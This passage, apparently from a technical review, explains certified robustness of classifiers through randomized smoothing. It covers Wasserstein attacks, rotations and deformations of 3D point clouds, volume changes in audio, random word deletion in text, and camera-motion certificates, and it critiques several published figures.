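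Even networks trained against Wasserstein attacks, without a certificate, gain little robustness to geometric changes. On MNIST digits rotated by 20°, Hu and colleagues' Wasserstein-trained network was 79.1% accurate, compared with 91.9% for an ordinary network. The main exception was blur on CIFAR-10, where this training raised accuracy from 35.1% to 69.5% at the lightest setting.

Flow smoothing performed much better under attack than its certificates guarantee. On MNIST, the median radius at which the projected Sinkhorn attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius. Levine and Feizi ran this test before the two stronger attacks appeared, so the true gap is probably smaller. Smoothing was more robust than an undefended network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training did better than smoothing against large changes on MNIST and did better overall on CIFAR-10,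 though it had trained the network against the same weak attack used in the test.

### Intensity that appears or disappears

The Wasserstein distance compares images with the same total intensity. Wong and colleagues divided each image by its total before measuring the distance, so a dimmed image is at distance zero from the original. Hu and colleagues divided all pixel values by 30, and the supposedly robust MNIST network misclassified 86% of the test images. They therefore require the attacked image to have the same total as the original.

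A Wasserstein certificate requires the total pixel intensity to stay constant, so it does not cover a change in brightness, or a shifted photograph if new content at the edge alters the total. For colour images, each channel's total must stay constant, which also excludes a warmer tint. The classifier could divide each incoming image by its total, which would cancel uniform dimming apart from rounding, but a lamp that brightens one corner would still count as moving intensity there from the rest of the picture.

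Clipping causes a related problem for attacks. If an attack pushes a pixel above white, clipping it back to 1 removes some intensity from the image. Hu and colleagues found that clipping left the images from their stronger attack over budget by 50% on average, and by more than 200% in some cases. Wu and colleagues repaired their attacked images to preserve total intensity and keep pixels in the valid range. MNIST accuracy at radius 0.1 then rose from 42.6% to 63.4%, so a good part of the attack's earlier success came from images outside the threat model.

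The classifier's random flows also push pixels out of range. With σ = 0.01 on MNIST, the noise on each flow is about as large as the value of a white pixel, and four flows meet at every inner pixel, so nearly half of the black background becomes negative. The proof still holds, because the base classifier may accept any array of numbers and the flows preserve the total. The program may also clip the noisy picture before classifying it, since that clipping is part of the base classifier. However, the network has to learn from pictures with noise twice the black-to-white range, and the guarantee covers about 1.3 white pixels.

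### Later certificates and a test on heartbeats

Deterministic verifiers can also use flows. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) builds on the same result, that total flow bounds the Wasserstein distance. Turning flows into pixel values requires only additions and subtractions, so this step can be merged into a network's first operation if that operation is affine (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant). An existing verifier for ℓ1 balls or convex polytopes can then analyse the network with flows as its input. This avoids the problem with intervals, because the verifier limits the total flow instead of letting every pixel reach its extreme at once. The method extends to convolutional and recurrent networks where a suitable verifier exists for them.

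In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) applied both the attack and the smoothing to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity over time. A signal with one value per moment is like a single row of pixels, so the Wasserstein distance between two signals is the sum, over all moments, of the absolute difference between their running totals. The paper's attack clips each change to a maximum size and then reduces the distance step by step until the signal lies within the allowed ball. It reached success rates of up to 100%, 62% and 74% on three heartbeat datasets.

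Wang and colleagues found little benefit from flow smoothing on such data, although it should suit them because every change in a row corresponds to exactly one flow. They applied smoothing to signals that had already fooled the base classifier. Smoothing restored some accuracy against small attacks, but the gain levelled off at distances above 0.06 and was very small when the attack could make larger changes at individual moments. One likely reason is that their attack, as they describe it, does not keep the signal's total constant, so some of its changes cannot be written as flows.

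Their certified accuracies also call for caution. With σ = 0.01, they report 100% at radii below 0.01, although none of the networks they list is fully accurate on clean signals, so the figure probably excludes misclassified signals. They also used only 100 random copies per signal. At 95% confidence, even a unanimous vote among these can certify a radius of at most about 0.012, yet their curve keeps falling until 0.1. The values beyond 0.012 look like estimates computed from average scores, without the allowance for sampling error that a certificate needs.

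### Shifts of a whole population of images

The Wasserstein distance can also compare two collections of images, such as photographs taken in summer and in winter. Here an attacker or a change in weather replaces each image with another, rather than moving intensity between pixels. The distance is the average size of these replacements when the images are paired to make that average as small as possible. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) certify a classifier's accuracy over the shifted collection in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*.

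The classifier applies one random transformation to each input and returns the base classifier's answer, without taking a majority vote over many random copies. Let ψ(d) be an upper bound on the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between the distributions of random copies of two images at distance d. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If images shift by a distance of at most ε on average, accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε).

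For a single pair of images, the claim follows from the definition of ψ. It extends to the average because ψ is concave: it rises ever more slowly, so the average of ψ over many distances never exceeds ψ of the average distance. With σ = 0.8 and an average shift of 0.2, ψ is 0.10, so a classifier with 90% accuracy keeps at least 80%. Concentrating the budget on fewer images does not help the attacker. Shifting a tenth of the images by 2 and leaving the rest alone gives the same average shift but lowers accuracy by at most 7.9 points.

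Kumar and colleagues applied the theorem to colour, hue, brightness and saturation, choosing parameters that add when changes are applied in succession. On CIFAR-10, they compared the guaranteed accuracy with the measured accuracy of ordinary networks under random shifts. The guaranteed accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained without such changes. For small hue shifts, it almost matched the measured accuracy of a network trained with them.

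This is a stronger claim than a distributional certificate because it also covers images from a changed source, if the average change stays within ε and the labels stay the same. However, it limits only the average loss of accuracy. A tenth of the images could change by ten times ε, and the classifier might get most of those wrong.

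## What changes for 3D point clouds, sound and other non-image inputs?

A point cloud is a list of points in space, each with three coordinates. Laser scanners produce point clouds, and programs can also sample them from the surface of a computer-designed object. To rotate a cloud, a program multiplies each point's coordinates by a 3-by-3 matrix. The new coordinates can take any value, so no point has to move onto a grid and there is no interpolation error.

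If an attacker rotates a point cloud by γ about the vertical z axis and the classifier then rotates it by β about the same axis, the total rotation is β + γ, apart from rounding errors. A classifier that votes over random angles about this axis therefore gets the Gaussian radius without correction. The certificate also holds for each individual cloud, because rotating a received cloud back restores the original, which is not true of images.

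The guarantee covers rotations of the point coordinates, such as those a tilted scanner produces. When a real object turns in front of a scanner, some of its surface disappears from view and other parts appear. The point cloud then contains different points, a change that a rotation matrix cannot describe.

### Two quarter turns

Rotations about different axes cannot be combined by adding their parameters, because a sum is the same in any order but the result of these rotations can change. For example, an arrow pointing straight up has its tip at (0, 0, 1). A quarter turn about the x axis moves the tip to (0, −1, 0), and a quarter turn about the z axis then moves it to (1, 0, 0). In the opposite order, the turn about z leaves the tip where it is, and the turn about x moves it to (0, −1, 0).

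Each pair of quarter turns equals a single rotation of 120°, the first about the diagonal (1, 1, 1) and the second about the diagonal (1, −1, 1). Rotations in space are resolvable, because two of them always make a third for any point cloud, but they are not additive.

The Gaussian theorem assumes that an attack only moves the centre of the classifier's random distribution. But an attacker's rotation about one axis also changes the shape of a distribution of random rotations about other axes. Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, found the resulting distribution too complicated for a direct certificate.

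### A different proof for each transformation

TPC adapts the methods of *TSS* to point clouds and uses the simplest proof that each transformation allows. It first centres each cloud and scales it to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Shifting or resizing the cloud then has no effect on the classifier's output, so Chu and colleagues do not certify those transformations.

Rotation, shearing and twisting along the z axis are additive. Shearing moves a point sideways in proportion to its height, from (x, y, z) to (x + θ₁z, y + θ₂z, z). Twisting turns each point about the z axis by an angle θz, so a 20° twist turns the top and bottom of an object by up to 20° in opposite directions. Neither changes z, so the parameters of repeated shears or repeated twists add, and TPC uses the Gaussian radius. Twisting combined with z-rotation is also additive.

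Tapering makes an object wider at one end and narrower at the other by multiplying x and y by 1 + θz. Two tapers multiply them by

(1 + θ₁z)(1 + θ₂z) = 1 + (θ₁ + θ₂)z + θ₁θ₂z².

No single taper produces the z² term, so TPC covers the range with closely spaced tapers and certifies each tapered copy under Gaussian noise on the coordinates, as TSS-DR does for rotated images. The error bound is much easier to find than for images. With N points in the ball and M equal steps between −R and R, every tapered cloud lies within R√N/(2M) of one of the copies. For 64 points, R = 0.5 and M = 100, this bound is 0.02. A cloud of 1,024 points needs four times as many steps for the same bound.

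The same approach works for rotations about any axis. If two rotations differ by an angle of θ′ radians, the rotated clouds are at most θ′‖x‖ apart, where ‖x‖ is the norm of all the coordinates together. For 64 points, ‖x‖ is at most 8, so a one-degree difference moves the cloud by at most 0.14.

However, the grid has three dimensions, two for the direction of the axis and one for the angle, so halving the spacing requires eight times as many copies. In Chu and colleagues' scheme, a spacing parameter M requires about 4πM³ copies. For rotations of up to 10° and M = 10, that is about 12,600 copies, with an error bound of at most 0.16. At 10,000 noisy versions per copy, certifying one cloud would take more than 100 million runs of the network. The paper reports an average inference time of 9.56 milliseconds per cloud for rotations of up to 15°, which can hardly include certification on this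 scale.

Chu and colleagues also certify every linear change x → (I + A)x, where I is the identity matrix and A holds nine small numbers. Applying A and then B gives I + A + B + BA, so the product BA prevents simple addition. It stretches or squeezes the classifier's noise, and the proof lowers p_A to a corrected value p̃_A to allow for this. The certified radius for the norm of A is then

R = σD/(2 + σD), with D = Φ⁻¹(p̃_A) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p̃_A).

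For σ = 0.2 and p̃_A = 0.99, R is 0.32. R is always less than 1. No sensible certificate could reach 1, because a matrix A of norm 1 can flatten the object completely.

### How much TPC certifies

The experiments use ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, with 64 points per object. The base classifier is PointNet, an early and simple network for point clouds. The table compares TPC's certified accuracy with that of 3DCertify, a deterministic verifier that Lorenz and colleagues built in 2021 by extending DeepG to point clouds. A dash means Chu and colleagues list no result for 3DCertify.

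| Transformation | Range | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about z | ±20° | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Rotation about z | ±180° | 81.3% | – |
| Shearing | 0.03 | 83.4% | 59.8% |
| Shearing | 0.2 | 77.7% | – |
| Twisting | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| Twisting | ±180° | 64.3% | – |
| Tapering | ±0.1 | 78.1% | 69.0% |
| Tapering | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |
| Tapering | ±0.5 | 66.0% | – |
| Successive rotations about x, y and z | ±5° each | 69.2% | 49.6% |
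| Rotation about any axis | 10° | 69.2% | – |
| Rotation about any axis | 15° | 55.5% | – |
| Any linear change | norm 0.2 | 59.9% | – |
| Twist, taper and z-rotation together | 20°, 0.2, 1° | 63.1% | 4.6% |

Both 69.2% figures come from the same certificate. Three successive rotations of at most 5° each are equivalent to a single rotation of at most 8.8°, so a certificate for all rotations of up to 10° covers them.

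For rotation about the z axis, smoothing hardly improves on 3DCertify. It improves much more for twisting and wider tapering, where 3DCertify's bounds become loose. Training may explain some of the difference, since Chu and colleagues trained their own networks on transformed clouds and took 3DCertify's figures from its published results.

Certified accuracy rises with the number of points for TPC but falls for 3DCertify. For z-rotations of up to 3°, TPC reaches 90.5% with 1,024 points, while 3DCertify drops from 79.1% with 64 points to 32.3% with 1,024. PointNet becomes more accurate with more points, which raises p_A, but 3DCertify's verifier loses precision each time it bounds the largest value among many points.

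A better network also improves certified accuracy without any change to the proof. Replacing PointNet with the newer CurveNet raised it from 64.3% to 86.2% for twists of up to 180° and from 59.9% to 77.7% for linear changes of norm 0.2.

TPC can also certify labels for individual points, such as whether a point belongs to the wing or the tail of an aeroplane. On objects from the ShapeNet collection, it certified the correct label for 70.8% of points under all z-rotations. For z-rotations of up to 10°, it certified 86.1%, compared with 84.8% for 3DCertify.

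### 3DeformRS

*3DeformRS*, also from 2022, adapts DeformRS to point clouds. It represents each deformation as a displacement of every point and adds noise to the parameters that determine these displacements. The noise is uniform between −λ and λ for rotations, which gives a radius of λ(p_A − p_B), and Gaussian for other deformations. Each certificate uses 1,000 random copies and has an allowed error probability of 0.1%.

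The researchers tested four networks on ModelNet40 and on ScanObjectNN, which contains 2,902 scans of real objects in 15 categories. For z-rotation on ModelNet40, the average certified radius over the test clouds ranged from 44° for CurveNet to 151° for PointNet, although CurveNet is more accurate (93.8% against 85.9%). PointNet did better because it was the only network trained on clouds rotated about the z axis. When rotations about all three axes were possible, its average radius fell to 12°, the lowest of the four. On ScanObjectNN, where its training included no rotated clouds, its average radius for z-rotation was only 17°.

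Retraining two of the networks on rotated, shifted or twisted clouds improved certified accuracy in most cases and changed accuracy on unmodified clouds by less than 1.5 percentage points. Training on twisted clouds also improved the certificates for rotation.

### Comparing the two methods

For rotation about the z axis, TPC and 3DeformRS are nearly the same method. Both take a vote over random rotation angles, and the angles of successive rotations add exactly. With 64 points, 3DeformRS certifies 97.8% of clouds for rotations of up to 3°. This figure probably counts only correctly classified clouds, as the published results for 3DCertify do. TPC's closest figure also includes misclassified clouds. It certifies that the prediction cannot change for 99.0% of clouds under rotations of up to 20°, and for 95.2% under all z-rotations. On its own 64-point test, 3DeformRS stays above 90% for all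 z-rotations. These differences are too small, and the test sets and networks too different, to rank the methods.

The 3DeformRS figures are also somewhat optimistic. In this comparison, the researchers tried up to 18 noise levels for each cloud and kept the largest radius. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, so the combined figures do not describe any single classifier that someone could deploy. Taking the best of 18 tests raises the chance of an overstated certificate from 0.1% to as much as 1.8%.

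A more important difference appears when applying two transformations in turn is not the same as adding their parameters. 3DeformRS argues that certifying the parameters of a deformation is equivalent to certifying the input, because no interpolation takes place. This equivalence holds for shifts, shears, twists and rotations about one axis, but not for rotations about several axes. The method always computes the turn about x first, then y, then z. Suppose an arrow's tip is at (0, 0, 1), the attacker makes a quarter turn about z, and the classifier draws a quarter turn about x. The theorem assumes that the turn about x comes first, which would put the tip at (1, 0, 0). But the classifier receives a cloud that has already turned about z, so the tip ends up at (0, −1, 0).

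The 3DeformRS certificates for rotation about several axes, tapering and general affine maps therefore have the same limitation as those of DeformRS. They cover an attacker who changes the settings of a trusted program that deforms the clean cloud, but not one who supplies an already deformed cloud. TPC covers already deformed clouds for tapering, rotation about any axis and linear changes, but it needs a grid or a correction of p_A to do so. For rotations, a program can also run TPC's grid on a received cloud and obtain an individual certificate, because rotating that cloud back by the same angle recovers the original exactly. This does not work for tapering, since no taper exactly undoes another.

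3DeformRS and TPC need about the same amount of computation for additive transformations, where both use 1,000 random copies. 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise level on an ordinary processor and 7 to 8 seconds on a graphics processor. 3DCertify, on an ordinary processor, took about 13,000 seconds for a rotation of 1° and 89,000 for 10°, while 3DeformRS would need about 720 seconds for 18 noise levels. For rotations about any axis, 3DeformRS stays just as fast and TPC becomes much slower. However, only TPC's certificate covers a cloud that arrives already rotated.

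### Networks that ignore rotation by design

A network can also be rotation-invariant, meaning its answer is the same however the cloud is turned. One way to do this is to centre the cloud, line up its longest directions with the coordinate axes, and average the network's scores over the few poses that remain possible. An attacker then gains nothing by rotating the cloud, so smoothing over rotations is unnecessary.

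Smoothing can also make predictions invariant to rotation when the underlying network is an ordinary one. If the smoothed classifier rotates its input about the z axis by an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle, an attacker's z-rotation doesn't change the distribution of the total angle, so the smoothed prediction stays exactly the same. The 3DeformRS formula doesn't account for this invariance. For λ = 180°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it gives a radius of only 144°. Drawing uniformly from all 3D rotations makes the smoothed prediction invariant to rotation about any axis.

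Full rotation invariance is wrong for tasks where orientation matters. For example, a digit classifier that ignores all rotations cannot tell a 6 from a 9. Smoothing over a limited range of angles is better for such tasks.

Invariance to rotation also gives no protection against someone who moves individual points. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, combine an invariant base classifier with Gaussian noise on the coordinates. They prove that the smoothed classifier is still invariant to rotations, reflections, shifts and changes in the order of the points. Rotation invariance survives because rotating a noisy cloud rotates both the cloud and the noise, and rotated Gaussian noise has the same distribution as before. Invariance to size does not survive, because enlarging the cloud does not enlarge the noise. Making the smoothed classifier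 invariant to size as well requires rescaling each cloud to a standard size before adding noise.

The certificate then ignores the part of an attack that a rotation can undo. An attacked cloud x′ is safe if some rotation R brings it close enough to the original:

‖Rx′ − x‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The ordinary Gaussian certificate would count the whole rotation as a change to the points. In Schuchardt and Günnemann's experiments, the point clouds made from MNIST digits have an average norm of 10.67, so a 2° turn moves the points by about 0.37 in total. At σ = 0.1, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies gives a certified radius of only about 0.32.

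The experiments confirm this. Schuchardt and Günnemann moved the points at random by a total of 0.1 and then rotated the clouds by up to 10°. On both MNIST and ModelNet40, the ordinary certificate covered almost none of the clouds rotated by 2°, while the invariance-aware certificate covered a nearly constant share up to 10°.

Knowing that the classifier is invariant can strengthen the certificate further in some cases. The usual proof assumes the worst-case classifier that fits the vote, even if that classifier is not invariant. Restricting the proof to invariant classifiers gives the best possible certificate. For shifts, this is no better than ignoring the shift. For rotations, it is always stronger. For a tiny cloud of norm 0.01 with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, the certified radius grows from about 0.4 to 0.73. But real clouds are far larger than the noise, and in the tests with rotated clouds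 the stronger certificate did not prove any additional clouds safe, so the simple version is enough in practice.

Twisting, tapering and shearing remain a problem for invariant networks, because no rotation can undo them. A taper of 0.1 can move 64 points by a total of up to 0.4, but when Chu and colleagues used coordinate noise, they certified 70.8% of 64-point clouds at a radius of only 0.1. Smoothing over the taper or twist itself is therefore better, but it can destroy the invariance. A vote over random twists about the z axis preserves invariance to rotations about that axis, because the twist and the rotation give the same result in either order, but it does not preserve invariance to rotations about other axes.

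Real scanners also lose points and pick up stray ones. *PointGuard* (2021) certifies against an attacker who can change, add or delete a limited number of points. It reports 69.7% certified accuracy on ModelNet40 when the attacker can arbitrarily change 30 points.

### Volume, speed and pitch

A digital sound recording is a list of numbers that give the air pressure at regular intervals. Changing the volume by γ decibels multiplies every number by 10^(γ/20). Raising the volume by 3 decibels and then by 2 multiplies them by 1.41 × 1.26 = 1.78, the same as a single increase of 5 decibels.

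The classifier can therefore draw a random volume change in decibels and use the Gaussian radius. With σ = 3 decibels, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certificate covers changes of up to 3.8 decibels either way, which multiply the amplitude by a factor between 0.64 and 1.56.

Fischer and colleagues tested audio classification to show that their method is not limited to images. Volume changes suit it well because they involve no resampling, so rounding is the only source of error unless the sound exceeds the loudest value the file can store. A 16-bit file has 65,536 possible values, and rounding changes each number by at most half a step. For one second of sound with 16,000 numbers, the total error has a norm of at most 0.002 on a scale where the loudest value is 1. If the classifier then raises the volume by 20 decibels, the error grows tenfold to 0.02, which a little nested noise on the signal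 can still absorb. The error bounds that Fischer and colleagues computed separately for each rotated picture averaged 0.34 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. If an attacker makes a recording so loud that its peaks are cut off, successive volume changes no longer add up, for the same reason as with clipped brightness.

Changing the speed of a recording raises the same difficulties as transforming an image. When two speed changes are combined, their factors multiply, so the logarithms add, but a recording stores values only at fixed moments. Changing the speed therefore requires interpolating between those moments, and speeding the sound up can remove high frequencies that slowing it down will not restore. Changing the pitch without changing the length is harder still, because software usually cuts the sound into short overlapping pieces and reassembles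 them, and two successive shifts do not give the same result as one combined shift.

A grid of closely spaced speeds would avoid composing two changes, but it would have to be very fine. Changing the speed by 1% shifts the end of a one-second recording by about 10 milliseconds, which is ten waves of a 1,000-hertz tone. For speed changes of up to 10% either way, the grid would need about 6,300 copies to keep the phase of such a tone within 0.1 radians of the nearest copy's throughout the recording.

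### Text and other sequences

An attacker can insert, delete or replace words in a text, and there is no sensible way to add Gaussian noise to a word. Smoothing can instead delete words at random. Suppose the classifier deletes each word with probability 0.9 and an attacker replaces three words. All three replacements are deleted with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and what is left could equally have come from the original text. The attack can therefore lower the winning class's share of the vote, p_A, by at most 0.271, so the answer is safe if p_A exceeds 0.771 on the original text.

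*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, because long texts can usually lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable. This complicates the proof, since an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. On four language tasks, the median number of altered texts that a certificate covers grew by a factor of up to 10³⁰ compared with earlier methods. Each further permitted edit multiplies the number of possible texts by many thousands, so even a factor this large can come from a small number of extra edits.

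Smoothing by random deletion does not help much with sound, even though a recording is also a sequence. A one-decibel volume change is barely audible, but it alters nearly every value in the recording and so counts as thousands of edits.

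## Can the guarantee cover a camera that moves?

When a camera moves, nearby things shift across the picture more than distant ones, so no single shift, rotation or scaling turns the old picture into the new one. Surfaces that were hidden behind an object also come into view. A program that has only the old picture therefore cannot work out what the camera would record from 5 cm further to the right. Researchers who certify against camera motion use a 3D model of the scene, from which a program can render the view from any position.

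### From a point in the room to a pixel

Suppose that a point lies X metres to the right of the camera's line of sight and Z metres in front of the camera. It appears in column c + fX/Z of the picture, where c is the central column and f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves to the right by t, the column becomes

c + f(X − t)/Z.

The point moves left by ft/Z pixels, where Z is its distance from the camera. Suppose the image is 160 pixels wide, f is 386 pixels, and the camera moves t = 5 cm. An object 2.8 m away then shifts by 386 × 0.05/2.8 = 6.9 pixels, but a wall 5.8 m away shifts by only 3.3. A strip of wall 3.6 pixels wide therefore appears along the object's right edge, and a strip of the same width disappears along its left edge.

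Moving forward by t changes the column to c + fX/(Z − t), which pushes everything outward from the centre. This effect is weaker, since moving 10 cm towards the same object shifts it by at most 3 pixels, even at the edge of the picture. Turning the camera on the spot is simpler, because all points on one line of sight stay together whatever their distance. New parts of the scene appear only at the borders, though a turn of 2.5° already moves the centre of the picture by 17 pixels.

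### Voting over random camera positions

*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the first smoothing certificate for camera movement. Its smoothed classifier draws random camera movements from a normal distribution, renders the view after each one and returns the base classifier's most frequent prediction. It renders these views from a coloured point cloud of the whole room, with points 2.5 mm apart. The renderer projects every point into the image and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point that lands in it.

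Rendering each picture from the camera's final position avoids the interpolation error of rotated images. If the attacker moves the camera by 3 cm and the classifier moves it by another 2 cm, the program renders one picture with the camera 5 cm from its original position and never resamples the attacker's picture. Movements along one axis, or turns about one axis, therefore add exactly, and the Gaussian radius applies.

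The theorem also allows a translation combined with a turn by θ about a fixed axis. The prediction is safe if

√((θ/σ_θ)² + (t_x/σ_x)² + (t_y/σ_y)² + (t_z/σ_z)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The proof assumes that such combined movements also add, which is not quite true. If the attacker has turned the camera sideways by 7°, a random step of 10 cm "forward" lands 1.2 cm to the side. The formula still holds if the random steps have the same σ in every direction, because rotating that distribution leaves it unchanged, but otherwise the formula needs a correction. The experiments are unaffected because each one moves the camera along or about a single axis.

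Hu and colleagues built a dataset called MetaRoom for these experiments. It contains 20 household objects, such as an apple and a laptop, each alone on a table in a simulated room. The table below gives their results for a 50-layer network trained on randomly moved views. "Under attack" means the worst of 100 camera positions within the range.

| Movement | Range | Benign | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Unsmoothed, under attack |
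|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and back | ±10 cm | 86.7% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7% | 70.8% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Up and down | ±5 cm | 94.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 84.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Tilt up and down | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 86.7% | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Turn left and right | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 93.3% |

In every row, the certified accuracy is higher than the unsmoothed network's accuracy under attack, whereas for rotation alone on ImageNet it was lower. But this task is much easier, because each class is one particular object, the room is always the same, and the researchers gave the walls and furniture a rough texture to avoid reflections. The test set has only 120 pictures, so one picture changes the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

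The certificates also need fairly stable votes. The noise level σ equals the limit of the range in each row, so p_A must exceed 0.841. At the researchers' settings of 1,000 random views and 99% confidence, about 870 views must receive the correct label.

This classifier is awkward to use on a robot because it must vote over views around wherever the attacker has left the camera. Rendering those views requires the camera's position and an up-to-date model of the scene, including the object to be recognised. Otherwise, the robot has to move the real camera and take many photographs. Hu and colleagues list the need for a dense point cloud and the amount of computation as limitations.

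They also tried voting on a real robot arm with a mounted camera, using ten random views for each prediction and no certificates. The task was to recognise six differently shaped objects while the camera moved by up to 1.25 cm or 2.5°. Voting raised accuracy under the worst of ten movements by zero to 3.5 points, depending on the axis, which is at most four pictures across 114 test positions. This result slightly supports voting over views but does not test the theorem.

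### Pixel noise instead of random positions

Because rendering takes most of the computing time, *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) smooths over pixel noise and covers the range of camera positions with closely spaced views, much as TSS-DR does for rotated images. The resulting certificate is distributional. The program renders the views once, before deployment. To classify a picture later, the system needs only noisy copies of it, with no scene model or camera movement.

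What remains is to bound the error between neighbouring views. Because each pixel shows a single point of the scene, its colour stays constant while the camera moves and then jumps when another point takes over. The bound follows in three steps:

1. For every pixel, find the shortest stretch of camera movement over which it shows the same point. Space the views no further apart than the shortest stretch of any pixel.
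2. Between two neighbouring views, each pixel can then jump at most once. At any position in between, it has the colour it has in one view or in the other.
3. Let D be the ℓ2 distance between the two views. The squared distances from the in-between picture to the two views add up to exactly D², so the nearer view is at most D/√2 away.

As with TSS-DR, the largest D/√2 must stay below the smallest certified radius. If neighbouring views differ by D = 0.6 and σ is 0.5, p_A must be above 0.80 for every view.

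For movements of up to 10 mm forward or back, Hu and colleagues used about 3,500 views, spaced 0.006 mm apart, which is still coarser than the theorem requires. They chose a spacing that satisfies its condition for over 99% of pixels, not all of them, and averaged the number of views over the test images. Certified accuracy barely changed when they added more views, so the shortcut may not matter in practice, but the published figures are not strict certificates.

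A second version of the method needs no model of the whole room, only a single picture with a distance for every pixel, which a depth camera or a stereo pair can supply. But it assumes that any surface coming into view lies behind, or level with, some already visible point that lands within δ pixels of it. The formula for the spacing gives a usable value only if δ is below half a pixel, because a point can move at most one pixel's width before leaving that pixel. In the earlier example, moving the camera 5 cm sideways uncovers a strip 3.6 pixels wide. The middle of the strip is 1.8 pixels from anything previously visible, so the assumption fails. A movement of 5 mm would uncover a strip only 0.36 pixels wide. The researchers report no measured values of δ.

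The comparison covers camera movements of up to 10 mm forward or back. The denoiser in the last column is a diffusion model that removes the pixel noise before classification.

| Method | Rendered views | Time per picture | Certified | Certified with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion smoothing | 10,000 | 2,086 s | 49.1% | – |
| Pixel noise, full scene model | 3,500 | 173 s | 22.3% | 39.2% |
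| Pixel noise, one picture with distances | 5,900 | 480 s | 23.1% | 40.0% |

The paper's abstract reports "approximately 80% certified accuracy" with 30% of the views. That 80% is the ratio of 39.2% to 49.1%, not a share of images. The times appear to be for the version without the denoiser, so the twelvefold gain in speed and the 39.2% probably come from different versions. Testing 10,000 noisy copies of each of 3,500 views in 173 seconds would take about 200,000 network runs per second, so the program presumably used far fewer copies for most views.

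The comparison also puts the older method at a disadvantage. To keep the base classifiers the same, the researchers gave it networks trained for pixel noise, and it certified 49.1% at 10 mm. With its own networks in 2022, it had certified 81.7% at ten times the range, using 1,000 random views instead of 10,000, which is fewer than either version of the newer method needs. A grid also needs more views as the range grows. At the same spacing, ±10 cm would take about 35,000 views, while the number of random positions need not grow. The real advantage of pixel noise is that a deployed system can classify a picture without moving the camera or rendering anything.

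### When the car ahead turns

A self-driving car has to find objects as well as name them, and often combines a camera with a laser scanner. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies such combined systems against the car ahead turning by up to 30° either way, or its distance varying between 10 and 15 m. The camera stays still, but the difficulty is the same as when the camera moves, because a turning car hides some of its surfaces and shows others.

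The classifier's certificate guarantees that one label keeps winning a vote. A detector instead returns numbers: a confidence between 0 and 1, and seven values for the position, size and heading of a box around the car. Huang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the pixels and to the scanner's points, with separate standard deviations σ_x and σ_p, and take the median of each number over the noisy copies. They cover the range with a grid of angles or distances. Let M_x and M_p be the largest pixel and point errors between any allowed position and the nearest grid position. The median confidence at any position in the range is then at least as high as the lowest q-quantile on the grid, with

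q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).

When both standard deviations are 0.25, M_x = 0.15 and M_p = 0.20, q is Φ(−1), or about 0.16. The system is then guaranteed to report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8 if no more than 16% of the noisy copies at each grid position give a lower confidence.

A second certificate guarantees a minimum overlap between the predicted box and the true box, measured as the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. If a predicted box of the right size is 4 m long and sits 1 m too far forward, this ratio is 0.6. The program bounds each of the seven numbers above and below, then computes the smallest overlap that any combination within those bounds could give.

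The tests used 62 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA for each change. "Found" means a guaranteed confidence of at least 0.8, and "placed" means a guaranteed overlap of at least 0.5.

| System | Sensors | Turn ±30°: found | Turn ±30°: placed | Distance 10–15 m: found | Distance 10–15 m: placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Laser scanner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
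| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's introduction reports 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified overlap for turns, but these figures come from different systems, and no system in the table achieves both. Using two sensors doesn't always help, since FocalsConv does worse than the camera alone when the distance varies. Some of the certified figures of 0% are due to loose bounds. For turns of up to 10°, FocalsConv placed the car correctly in every scene under attack, but its certified figure was 0%, probably because the bound combines the worst values of all seven numbers. Huang, Chu and colleagues added a third combined system, MVX-Net, in the version of the paper they published in 2025.

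### What researchers have checked outside the simulator

All of these certificates rest on assumptions about the scene, and none of the three papers tests its certificates on real pictures. The two camera methods assume that only the camera moves, that surfaces look the same from every side, and that a real camera records what the program renders. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that rendered images may differ from real ones and that they did not validate their method in the real world. *COMMIT* assumes that the error between two grid positions is never larger than the difference between those positions. Its researchers checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

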